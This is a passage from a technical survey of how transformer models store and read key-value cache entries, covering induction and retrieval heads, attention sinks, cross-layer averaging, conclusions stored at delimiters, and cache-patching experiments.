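The donor and recipient prompts must line up token by token because keys encode position. Wu and Shomali used single-token values and checked that the copied passages had the same positions in both prompts. Mao and colleagues made only edits that kept the text the same length.

An irrelevant donor differs from the recipient only in something the question doesn't ask about, so it measures the effect of merely disturbing the cache. Without that comparison, it is easy to mistake a general disturbance for a transfer of content. In Wu and Shomali's smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, a relevant donor moved the score towards its own answer by only 0.57 more than an irrelevant one did.

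Copying an equal number of random positions tests whether the chosen positions matter more than others. Li found that the eight downstream positions with the largest effect recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision in three Qwen3 and Llama models, while eight random ones recovered at most 0.035. For Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, Li reports 0.95 for the chosen positions and 0.48 for the random ones. Random positions recovered about half as much as the chosen ones in those models, which weakens the claim that a few tokens carry the decision there. Researchers should also choose the positions on one set of prompts and test them on another, since a ranking will always look good on the prompts that produced it.

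A coherence check tests whether the patched model still writes normal text and answers questions that the transplant should not affect. Without it, a damaged model that merely stops giving the old answer could be mistaken for a success. The patching software also needs testing, which Mao and colleagues did by recomputing every position and comparing the result with a clean run. For Qwen3-8B, the answer scores matched, but the stored values differed by more than their preset tolerance, which they attributed to 16-bit rounding.

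### Decodability as a guide to deletion

Some methods for shrinking the cache keep or drop an entry according to how well software can reconstruct its content. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal*, tested whether that works for the entries of images. They used Gemma-4-12B, which takes pixels directly into the language model, and InternVL3.5-8B, which passes them through a separate vision encoder first. The questions came from TextVQA, a benchmark about reading text in photographs. Each image takes up about 250 to 275 tokens, which Zhou and colleagues grouped into 16 patches. For each patch they measured:

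- decodability, by training a decoder to redraw the image from the first layer's keys and values, and subtracting the score it got with the positions shuffled;
- attention, as the average weight that the question's tokens gave to the patch;
- use, as the fall in the log probability of the correct answer when they masked the patch.

The study fixed its main tests in advance, used 48 images to set the expected direction of the effect, and ran the tests on 72 others. Within each image, it correlated the patches' ranks on decodability with their ranks on use, after adjusting for attention, texture and position. The correlation was −0.009 in Gemma (95% interval −0.076 to 0.057) and −0.052 in InternVL (−0.113 to 0.010). The design had about a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. Attention did correlate with use, at 0.113 and 0.120, so the method could detect a real signal, though attention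 explained only about 1% of the variation.

The measure of use is noisy. The two models' scores for the same images correlated at only 0.12, which limits how strongly anything else could correlate with them. The deletion experiment depends less on single patches. The table shows the average fall in the correct answer's log probability and the remaining accuracy after removing 8 of the 16 patches.

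| Patches removed | Gemma: fall | Gemma: accuracy | InternVL: fall | InternVL: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Least attended | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Most decodable, after adjustment | 3.20 | 0.40 | 2.95 | 0.44 |
| Random | 3.04 | 0.33 | 3.53 | 0.46 |

A fall of 0.68 in the answer's natural log-probability roughly halves its probability, and a fall of 3.04 divides it by about 21. On that measure, removing the 4, 8 or 12 most decodable patches was no safer than removing as many random ones. Removing the least decodable patches instead didn't help either, according to an estimate that added up the single-patch effects.

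Deleting individual tokens instead of patches gave slightly different results. Removing the most decodable half or three quarters of the tokens did less harm than random deletion in both models, so high decodability was, if anything, a weak sign that a token could be removed. Attention was still the better guide at every level of deletion.

First-layer entries are an odd place to look for importance, because in Gemma each one depends only on the pixels behind its own token. Zhou and colleagues repeated the correlation test at two deeper layers of Gemma and again found no correlation. Masking single patches also misses information that several patches hold between them. Masking the whole image lowered the log probability by 8.1 in Gemma and 9.9 in InternVL, far more than masking most single patches did. The study covers two models and one kind of question, and its negative result is about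 pixels. Researchers have reported real savings with methods that reconstruct a model's internal features instead.

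## How a later token finds and reads an entry

In Zhou and colleagues' image tests, attention was only a weak guide to which entries the model used. An attention weight depends on an entry's key but not on its value, so an entry can receive most of the weight and contribute almost nothing because its value is close to zero. An entry with the right value can also go unread because its key doesn't match the query.

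### A read with two entries

Suppose a head has the query (4, 3) and the cache holds two entries. Entry A has the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 0), and entry B has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 1). Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the scores are 4 and 3. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B, so the output is (0.73, 0.27). The table shows the effect of adding a vector of length 0.5 first to A's key and then to its value.

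| Change to entry A | Weight of A | Weight of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.27 | (0.73, 0.27) |
| Key moved by (−0.5, 0) | 0.27 | 0.73 | (0.27, 0.73) |
| Value moved by (−0.5, 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | (0.37, 0.27) |
| Key moved by (0.3, −0.4) | 0.73 | 0.27 | (0.73, 0.27) |
| Value moved by (0.3, −0.4) | 0.73 | 0.27 | (0.95, −0.02) |

The first key edit lowers A's score from 4 to 2 and nearly triples B's contribution, although B hasn't changed, because the attention weights must sum to 1. The matching edit to A's value changes only A's contribution, in proportion to A's weight. The second key edit has no effect here because it is at right angles to the query, but it would change the score for a query that isn't at right angles to it. The same edit to the value does change the output, as would a value edit in any other direction.

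The effect of a key edit also depends on how close the scores are. If A led B by ten points, losing two of them would lower its weight only from 0.99995 to 0.9997. A value edit is scaled by the entry's weight, so if the weight is 0.001, only a thousandth of the edit reaches the output. To make the model read such an entry, one has to change the key or the query.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective*, write this division as $Y = UKq + \varepsilon$. The rows of $K$ are the stored keys, which determine what queries can reach an entry. The columns of $U$ are the values as they arrive in the residual stream, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The equation is a simplification for deciding which entries to delete. Because it puts the softmax into the noise term, the equation leaves out competition between entries.

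### Induction heads

In the example, each key described its own token. Trained models also put information about one token into the key of another. The simplest known case is the induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier. Suppose a story contains "Nadia Petrov" at positions 12 and 13, where each word is one token, and the model has just reached "Nadia" again at position 400.

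1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 13 attends one position back and adds a trace of "Nadia" to the residual stream of "Petrov".
2. In a later layer, the induction head's key matrix picks up that trace. The entry for "Petrov" now has a key that marks it as following "Nadia" and a value that carries "Petrov".
3. At position 400, the induction head computes its query from the current token, "Nadia". The query matches the key at position 13. It doesn't match the key at position 12, because some other word came before the first "Nadia".
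4. The head adds the value from position 13 to the residual stream at position 400, which raises the score of "Petrov" as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers. "Petrov" and the second "Nadia" share no information at the start, so an earlier layer has to write the connection first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the usual name for this step, K-composition, which means that the output of one head enters the key of a later one. The key matters most here because the current token is visible and can supply the query by itself. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studied masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text. A blank contains no information about its own content, so these models have to build the query, as well as the key, from a neighbouring token.

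By position 400, the model no longer needs the entry at position 12 for this read, so masking that entry should leave the read intact. Masking the entry at position 13 should stop it. If an experimenter replaced the key at position 13 with the one it would have had after "Oleg", a later "Oleg" should retrieve "Petrov". Models appear to use stored addresses similarly when they track which item is in which box.

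Elhage and colleagues described the two-head circuit in 2021, and Olsson and colleagues found evidence in 2022 that it supports learning from examples in the prompt. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing induction heads damaged this ability in small models built only from attention layers, but the mechanism is more complex in larger ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same test on three models predicting synthetic token sequences. Setting all induction heads to zero reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect, so the general disruption from zeroing heads can't explain the drop.

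### Retrieval heads

A question about a long report may share few words with the sentence that answers it, so matching a repeated token is often not enough. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified heads that copy from anywhere in a long context. Its test hides a short sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant document and asks about it. As the model writes each token of the answer, a head scores a point if its highest attention is on that same token in the needle. The highest-scoring heads are the retrieval heads. The paper found that chat and long-context versions of a model used the same retrieval heads as the base model, which suggested that the set of these heads is small and fixed.

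Later work still describes the set of retrieval heads as small, but no longer as fixed. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) scored heads separately at each step of the answer instead of averaging over many texts.

| Model | Attention heads | Retrieving at an average step | Retrieving at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 |
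| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 |

On average, under 2% of the heads retrieve at a given step, though the number varies widely. Between 11% and 36% of all heads retrieve at some point. Successive steps share about a quarter to a half of their retrieval heads.

Lin and colleagues also ran each step twice, first normally to find the active retrieval heads, then with some of those heads switched off. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0 as the number of switched-off heads rose to 20. Other heads partly took over, including several from the fixed list that averaging produces, but they didn't restore the answer. Switching off the same number of heads from the fixed list, or random heads, did much less damage. The comparison favours the active heads, though, because they were selected in the first run for pointing at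 the token the model was about to write. The result shows that the model needs some head to fetch the token, but it is weaker evidence that these heads have a special role at other steps.

Which heads count as retrieval heads also depends on the test. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compared two detection methods, whose results overlapped by 22% in a Qwen model and 47% in an OLMo model. Removing the heads on the paper's main list still destroyed recall, while removing random heads didn't. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) adds that a score based on exact copying can miss heads that support paraphrase or reasoning. Such a score is also likely to miss heads that read a stored conclusion, since the conclusion may not appear in the text.

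The newest counts come from models with 0.6 billion parameters. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found four retrieval heads in one of them (4.2% of the heads that attend to the whole text) and seven after continued pretraining. Models with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads, so they used a larger share of their attention capacity for retrieval.

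Retrieval heads look up entries when the question comes, but they also help the model process the prompt, so they shape the entries that later tokens read. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) removed these heads from vision-language models and found more damage when they were missing during prefill as well as decoding. Removing the top 1% left much of the models' retrieval ability intact, while removing 10% made them repeat themselves, which suggests the cut had reached heads with other functions. *SEAL* (2025) removed single heads from a 7-billion-parameter model and changed its accuracy on a number-lookup task by about 20% or more in either direction, so some heads interfere with retrieval.

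### Attention sinks

Often no entry is useful to a head, but the softmax weights must still add up to one, so the head has to read something. If a query scores 0 with both entries in the two-entry example, each gets half the weight, and the head outputs (0.5, 0.5), an even mix of two irrelevant values. Adding a third entry whose key scores 5 and whose value is zero changes this. The third entry takes 98.7% of the weight, and the output shrinks to about (0.007, 0.007). If a later query scores 8 with entry A and the other scores stay the same, A takes 95% of the weight and the third entry has little effect.

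An attention sink is an entry, usually the first token's, that draws heavy attention from many tokens regardless of its meaning. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, which gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average and 83% in one layer. Xiao and colleagues named the pattern in 2023 and showed that a model's performance collapses when software evicts the first few tokens during a long stream of text. Without those tokens, the softmax has to spread the sink's weight over the remaining entries, whose values aren't small.

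*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that the softmax is a cause of attention sinks in one task. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. If it gave ordinary tokens noticeable weight at a position without a trigger, their values would have to be almost zero to keep the output at zero, and the model would then have nothing to average when the trigger came. A one-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position without a trigger. With several layers, the proof guarantees this only for at least one layer and one position. A model whose weights needn't add up to one can solve the task with no weight on the first token.

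In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time, to find what causes attention sinks. They measured the sink ratio, roughly the share of heads in which the first token draws attention above a threshold. The ratio was 46.0% in the standard model. When they gave each head a gate, a learned multiplier that can shrink the head's output depending on the current token's representation, the ratio fell to 6.4% and the model predicted text equally well. Gates that stayed the same for every input left the ratio above 40%. Training only on predictions far into a text also cut it, to between 1.2% and 13%. They conclude that sinks are a makeshift gate, which lets a head ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

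The sink's key originates in an early feed-forward block, which raises a few numbers in the first token's residual vector to extreme sizes, known as massive activations. After the rescaling before each attention step, those few numbers dominate the vector, so the key is nearly the same in every text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can go through the same process, so heavy attention to a delimiter token doesn't by itself show that the model has stored anything there. Sinks can also form without massive activations. Adding an extra rescaling step cut the largest values from 3,818 to 520 and left the sink ratio at 44.7%.

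Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, reached a similar view of the cause using models with 10 to 350 million parameters. A gate that depended only on each stored value did not remove the attention sink, but a mechanism controlled by the query did. OpenAI's gpt-oss models include such a mechanism, a phantom entry with a learned score and no value, where a head can place unwanted attention weight.

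*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a recurrent model without softmax attention. This result doesn't fit an explanation based only on the softmax. However, the measurement uses an attention matrix reconstructed from the model's equations and an adapted sink score, so it may describe a different effect. Ran-Milo cites earlier work that found no sinks in Mamba-based models.

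A sink can also contribute to the output. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in vision transformers. Some had values less than a fifth of the usual size, and setting those values to zero changed little. Others had values of ordinary size and added nearly the same vector to every position, and removing that contribution changed the output. In language models, the causal mask makes the first token's entry depend only on that token, so a sink there can supply a fixed vector but can't summarise the text that follows. A sink at a later full stop could also summarise the text before it.

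### Averaging entries across layers

In October 2026, Verma, Kim and colleagues (*VFOLD*) compared keys and values more directly in a real model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They grouped its layers into neighbouring pairs and, for each token, replaced the two layers' keys with a shared average. In a separate run, they did the same with the values. They left the first four tokens, where sinks form, and the latest 128 unmerged. They measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

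| Cache | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Full | 80.7% |
| Keys averaged | 2.7% |
| Values averaged | 79.5% |

The cosine similarity between adjacent layers, which measures whether two vectors point the same way, was close to zero for both keys and values, so similarity between layers doesn't explain the difference. Verma and colleagues suggest that the softmax amplifies errors in keys, while errors in values only pass into a weighted sum. Averaging two unrelated values leaves half of the right value plus half of the unrelated one. Averaging keys likewise halves the right score and adds half of an unrelated score. If one entry scores 10 and a thousand others score 0, it gets 96% of the weight, but at a score of 5 it gets only 13%.

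The direct comparison covers one model and one benchmark. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, at 16,000 tokens, averaging the values lowered the same model's score from 92.5 to 79.6. The model still found a single hidden sentence at least 94% of the time, but its score for picking out the most common words fell from 81.8 to 2.2. Values are therefore less sensitive to averaging than keys, but averaging them can still sharply lower scores on some tasks.

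Most of that loss came from the layers' different coordinates. Before averaging, Verma and colleagues fitted a linear map that converts one layer's values into its neighbour's coordinates, and adjusted the model's weights to keep its function exactly the same. With this step, the RULER score was 91.1 and the common-words score 75.3. The conversion works because a value goes through only a weighted sum and a matrix multiplication, so a later matrix can undo the map. Rotary encoding rules out most such maps for keys, because a map would have to give the same result whether it came before or after the rotation.

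Keys can remain usable after other kinds of loss. ThinK, an existing method, keeps only the half of each key's numbers that are most important to the queries. In Verma and colleagues' tests, it lowered the same model's RULER score only to 88.9.

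## Conclusions stored at punctuation and line breaks

Besides the words that induction heads retrieve, cache entries can hold something the text never states, such as an inference the model made while processing the text. Suppose a prompt gives an order's status as "shipped" and then a rule that staff may cancel only pending orders. Every position after the rule can attend to both, so the model may infer at one of them that it must refuse to cancel the order, before any customer asks. That conclusion is stored in later entries than the ones for "shipped". If the model's decision relies on it, updating only the entries for "shipped" won't change what the model does.

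### Earlier work on delimiters

Delimiter tokens, such as full stops, commas and line breaks, are a plausible place to store conclusions, because they mean little by themselves and come just after a complete clause or sentence. Tigges and colleagues found in 2023 that punctuation gathers information about a text's sentiment, according to *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025). Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic later found that a model had stored a planned rhyme on a line break.

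Chauhan and colleagues tested how much models depend on punctuation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the residual vectors to zero, one layer at a time, either at the full stops and question mark or everywhere else. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for the right answer in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

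The question mark accounts for much of the GPT-2 result. It is the last token of each puzzle, and the model predicts its answer from the last position, so the question mark has to be sufficient in the final layer. Full stops alone were necessary but not sufficient in GPT-2's first five layers. Zeroing also has the weaknesses described earlier.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers copied the vector at the first full stop from a prompt that began with "Ben is purple" into one that began with "Dave is nice", then asked whether Ben was purple. DeepSeek answered from the copied vector about 60% of the time at layer 4, compared with about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it was very weak in Gemma. In DeepSeek and GPT-2, swapping the words of the sentence stopped working at about the same layer, which suggests that the sentence's content had moved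 to the full stop by then.

### A rule, a field and a decision

In June 2026, Li made the stronger claim that models work out the decision that a rule and a fact imply while reading the prompt, store it mainly at later delimiters, and then read it from there. The test prompts imitate customer-service agents. In one version, the agent may cancel an order only if its status is pending, so changing the status from pending to shipped changes the right action from cancelling to denying. Another version, about 958 tokens long, gives the customer's account role, a rule that suspended users get no refunds, thirty filler rules, a list of tools and a refund request. Changing the role in this version alters two tokens.

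The experiment compares the model's decision under four cache conditions. Because of the causal mask, the entries before the field are the same in all four.

| Cache | Field's entries | Entries after the field | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Old | Old | 0 by definition |
| Field only | New | Old | −0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Everything after the field | New | Rebuilt | 1.0 |
| Clean run | New | New | 1 by definition |

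The last two rows describe the same cache, apart from rounding, so recovery had to be 1.0 after rebuilding everything, and that result only confirms that the software works. The informative result is the field-only row, where the cache contained the new status but the model still acted on the old one. Recovery was similar for Gemma-2-9B, at 0.005, and Li reports values near zero for Qwen3 models.

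Li also ran the experiment in reverse, leaving the field alone and replacing the later entries with ones from a run that reached the opposite decision. Two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B followed the false conclusion even though the field contradicted it, with recoveries of 0.98 to 1.02. This mostly follows from the field-only result, since whatever the field doesn't supply has to come from the entries after it. Replacing only the eight most influential positions is a harder test, and it flipped the decision in most prompts.

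### Whether the later entries hold a conclusion or a copy

To rule out that the later entries simply contain copies of the word "shipped", Li kept the field fixed and changed one word in the rule, the trigger, which names the account role to refuse. When the role is "verified admin", a rule against verified admins requires the agent to escalate the request, while a rule against suspended users allows the refund. Copying the entries after the trigger from the other run transferred the whole change in decision, with recoveries of 0.998 to 1.009 in three models. Copying only the trigger's own entry gave recoveries between −0.007 and 0.007.

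A copy of the field alone cannot explain this result, because the field was identical in both runs. The later entries could still hold a copy of the trigger, which the last token then compares with the field. In a further test, Li copied all the later entries from a run that reached the same conclusion with the other role and the other trigger. A copied trigger would have clashed with the recipient's own field and changed the decision, but the decision moved by only 2 to 4% of the gap.

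This test does not rule out that the later entries contain separate copies of the field and the trigger, which the model has yet to compare. A linear probe can help here. Let $f$ be +1 or −1 for the two roles and $t$ be +1 or −1 for the two triggers. The agent must refuse when the two match ($ft=1$). If a linear probe has only separate copies, it computes something of the form $af+bt+c$, which can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A linear probe can therefore read the conclusion reliably only from a vector in which the model has already combined the field and the trigger.

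In the Qwen3 and Llama models, Li's probes could read the conclusion at a later delimiter 31 to 39% of the way up the layers. The last token's preference, measured with the logit lens, settled on its final answer only at 73 to 77%. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the figures were 19 to 26% for the probes and 47 to 48% for the logit lens. This order fits the idea that the model stores the conclusion at the delimiter and uses it later at the last token. The size of the gap is weaker evidence, because the logit lens can miss information that a trained probe detects.

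Li tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses this information by taking the average difference between the delimiter's vectors for the two conclusions and adding only the part of the change along that direction. This recovered 0.22 to 0.23 of the decision, compared with 0.01 for a random direction and 0.02 for the direction a trained probe relied on. Removing the direction from a clean run weakened the decision by only about 0.17, so the model must also store the conclusion in other ways. The effect was smaller in Gemma-2-9B (0.10) and Mistral-7B (0.07), and close to zero in Qwen3-8B.

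A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to describe each vector as a sum of a few learned features, gave a similar result. Two of its features separated the two conclusions perfectly, but setting the best single feature to its value for the other conclusion changed almost nothing. Setting thirty features together recovered 0.54.

### How concentrated the storage is

Li's claim about location is based on the comparison, described earlier, between the eight most influential later positions and eight random ones. The table gives the recovery in each model.

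| Model | Eight chosen positions | Eight random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0.53 |

In Gemma and Mistral, the chosen and random shares add up to well over 1, so many positions probably hold overlapping versions of the conclusion. Or the prompts may have been short enough for random draws to include some of the chosen positions. The last two models also had a different task, cancelling or denying an order, and Li attributes the difference to that. Since the model and the task changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

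A second comparison, on the task with the changed trigger, covers four of the models. Swapping only the positions that Li identifies as holding the conclusion moved the decision by 0.68 to 0.82, while swapping all the other later positions moved it by 0.18 to 0.32. Gemma had one of the most concentrated results here, at 0.82 against 0.18, so its storage isn't always diffuse. Across the four models, the other positions account for a fifth to a third of the effect, which is too much to support Li's summary that everything except the stored conclusion is interchangeable.

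The evidence that these positions are punctuation is weaker. In a representative prompt, the most influential positions were the punctuation at the end of the rule and some tokens in the closing instructions, around the words that tell the model how to write its answer. The punctuation at the end of the rule comes before the customer's request, so the model drew any conclusion stored there while reading. The closing instructions come after everything the model needs, directly before the answer, so the model may be making its decision there, as it may be at the question mark in GPT-2.

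Only a few heads are involved in reading the conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the twelve late heads mentioned earlier recovered 0.78 of the decision, while the best five recovered 0.59 and the best one 0.19. Li found similar totals for twelve heads in Qwen3-8B (0.77), Gemma-2-9B (0.72) and Mistral-7B (0.82). The most influential head in each model gave 31 to 47% of its attention to a delimiter or similar position. Many more components are involved in writing the conclusion. Patching the strongest writing heads at a single position recovered only 0.08 to 0.28, which Li attributes to the conclusion being written at many positions. These head experiments used twelve prompts per model.

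### Where the claim is too broad

Li writes that the field's own entries drive less than 1% of the decision across models. Several of the paper's own numbers are higher:

- In Mistral-7B, updating only the field recovered 0.137 of the decision.
- With conversational phrasing instead of the template, recovery reached 0.054 in one model, although a two-step lookup stayed near zero.
- When the question asked for the field's value almost word for word, recovery was 0.25 to 0.63. The model can copy such an answer from the field and needs no conclusion.
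- In Llama-3.1-70B, with the field inside a long block of stored user memory, recovery was 0.55. It rose to 0.84 when Li also rebuilt 16 later tokens.

The paper presents the 70B result as a repeat of the same mechanism, but in that model the field's own entries recovered more than half the decision. A fairer claim is that models of 4 to 9 billion parameters depend far more on later entries than on the field when they make simple rule-based decisions and answer directly.

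The effect changes when the model reasons in writing before answering. With only the field updated, Qwen3-8B made the right decision every time when it wrote out its reasoning and never when it answered directly. In one case, it wrote 926 tokens of reasoning with the edited cache, compared with 249 after a clean run. The old conclusion was still in the cache, so the model must have gone back to the updated field while reasoning.

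A model also can't store a conclusion it can't reach. On harder decisions that depended on long user profiles, Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters answered at chance without written reasoning, while Llama-3.1-70B got 81% right.

One result suggests that stored conclusions help on longer texts. Li placed a user profile either before the rest of a conversation, where later tokens can build on it, or just before the question. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning, it did equally well with a 2,000-token profile in either position. With the early position, its accuracy was 9 percentage points higher at 16,000 tokens and 16 points higher at 32,000. The experiment doesn't rule out other ways that position can affect accuracy.

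The main prompts are synthetic, and the Gemma and Mistral comparisons used 18 prompts for the main task. Li works at Pine AI, and the paper uses the mechanism to argue for two ways to make agents cheaper to run, appending corrections and splicing in saved entries. Li therefore has a stake in the result, so independent evidence matters more than usual.

### Independent evidence

In 2026, three other groups found that later entries keep information from text the model can no longer attend to. None repeated the cancel-or-deny experiment.

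Li, Liu and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Meta (*KVEraser*, 2026) wanted to make a model behave as if a passage had never been in its prompt. They hid two sentences in long filler text, each giving a different "magic number" for the same key, and then tried to erase the earlier one from the cache of Qwen3-8B. Deleting its entries and closing the gap was unreliable. So was rebuilding the entries for 15% of the later text, either just after the deleted sentence or just before the question. Rebuilding the entries for all the later text worked. The experiment shows that the deleted sentence affected later entries in ways that changed the model's answers, but it doesn't show which entries carried the effect or that they stored a conclusion.

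*Positions Are Not Facts* makes a cleaner comparison, with 600 cases. Each prompt gives a set of facts and then changes some of them. For example, one prompt first names Mike Mignola, an employee of Dark Horse Comics, as the creator of the character Abe Sapien, and later names Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The paper masks the outdated record and asks who employed the creator according to the earlier facts. It then rebuilds the later cache entries with the record still masked and every position unchanged.

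| Model | Old facts, later entries kept | Old facts, rebuilt | Current facts, kept | Current facts, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 32.7% | 86.3% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2% | 60.3% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3% | 44.8% | 84.2% | 95.7% |

The later entries supported many answers about the old facts, and in the Qwen models they also interfered with answers about the current ones. Llama's gain on current facts was within the margin of error. Moving the existing entries to new positions changed accuracy on old facts by at most 1.2 points, so position doesn't explain the loss. In 520 of the 600 cases, the right answer was still visible somewhere in the text. The model lost the connection to it, which may have been a copied link ("Mignola created Abe Sapien") or the finished answer.

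Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, test storage more directly. In their prompts, one event sets register S to online or offline, and a later event states only that register M mirrors S. They removed the first event's cache entries, kept the second's, and asked for the state of M. The two versions of each prompt differed only in the removed event, so any difference in the answers had to come from information about that event stored in the kept entries. All 99 times the two versions led Qwen3-8B to different answers, the answers matched the removed event. In a larger repeat, only 131 of 256 pairs gave different answers, but 130 of those followed the removed event.

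Their probes also provide evidence on whether an entry can hold a combined result. They gave two registers opposite states and let a later event name one of them at random. As with the field and the trigger, a linear probe cannot find the answer from separate copies of the name and the states, so it succeeds only if the entry already combines them. Probes on the stored values of the later event recovered the right state 99 to 100% of the time in four models. Probes on the entry just before it, which came too early to include the name, were right at most 63% of the time.

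Yet the model often couldn't use the information that the probe detected. Qwen3-8B recovered the state 94% of the time when the later event described a flag as "made consistent with" a check result, but only 52% of the time, about chance, when it described the flag as "written from" the result. With the full text available, the models understood nearly all of the sixteen phrasings that Cai and Cai tried. Recovery was also worse for larger amounts of information. The model recovered a choice between two states 93% of the time, but a choice among four only at chance, and it recovered no three-digit numbers in 192 attempts. Probes could still read the two-way and four-way choices almost perfectly.

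Part of this work counts against Li. When the removed event implied a verdict, such as whether a reading exceeded a threshold, Qwen3-8B did no better than chance at giving the verdict from the remaining entries. It improved when the prompt told it to work out the verdict at that event and record it. In a related test, a similar instruction raised the share of pairs in which the answer followed the removed event from 6% to 51%. Gemma-4-12B's answers followed the event in 189 of 192 pairs after only a passing mention. Ministral-3-8B's almost never did, mainly because it wrote long deliberations without reaching a verdict.

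Both sets of results can be right. Li kept every entry after the field, hundreds of them in the longer prompts, while Cai and Cai kept only a few events. A conclusion spread over many positions would survive in Li's setup but might be too weak in Cai and Cai's. Li's prompts also include a rule and a request for an action, so the model can benefit from computing the decision early.

The entries that change most after an edit aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to the output. *PatchKV* (2026) compares stored values before and after an edit in the middle of a text, in three models. The similarity between old and new values was 0.68 to 0.75 near the edit and 0.97 to 0.99 at the far end of the text, but the edit's effect on generated text reached further than the large changes did. In Li's tests of Qwen3-8B on eight decision tasks, rebuilding the 14.5% of entries that had changed most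 produced the right decision only 13% of the time.

### Ordinary conversations and agent logs

Cai and Cai also looked for the effect in real long conversations. They removed the turns that stated an answer, kept the cache entries of later turns that mentioned the same subject, and compared these with entries computed from the same later turns in isolation. If the kept entries had stored the answer, they should have done better. Across 1,269 questions the two did equally well, to within about 3 percentage points, although the effect did appear in a deliberately planted example in the same set-up.

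Cai and Cai found a similar result in logs of an agent using search tools. In 242 of 247 logs, Qwen3-8B could still give the right answer after they dropped the tool output where it first appeared, and in 232 logs the answer also appeared as text elsewhere. They estimated the contribution of information absorbed by later entries at 1.35 on a log-odds scale, compared with 32.3 for keeping the tool output. In these logs, the model recovered dropped facts mainly from text where it had already written them down.

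## Records of changes and answers worked out at question time

Texts often describe changes, such as someone moving a parcel or a program giving a variable a new value. While processing such text, a model could write the outcome into the cache and simply retrieve it when a question comes. It could also store only the information it needs to work out the outcome at that point. Most experiments on this use simple scenarios in which items move between boxes.

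### The boxes task

Entity tracking is the ability to follow how the state of things mentioned in a text changes. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, tested it by giving models a list of boxes and their contents, followed by operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and asking what a box contains. If no operation affected that box, the model can copy the answer from the opening list, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports accuracy separately for each number of operations on the box in question.

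In 2023, only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models managed the entity-tracking task. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports the ability in far smaller models tested on naturalistic stories, and suggests that the earlier tests also required other abilities.

### Binding identifiers

To follow a change, a model first needs to link each item to its box. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with short texts that place one person, Alice, in the capital of France and another, Bob, in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model gives each pair of name and country an abstract label, a binding identifier, and adds it to the vectors of both members:

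$$Z_{\text{name}}=f(\text{name})+b(k),\qquad Z_{\text{country}}=g(\text{country})+b'(k)$$

Here $k$ is 0 for the pair with Alice and 1 for the pair with Bob. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country that has the same label as Bob.

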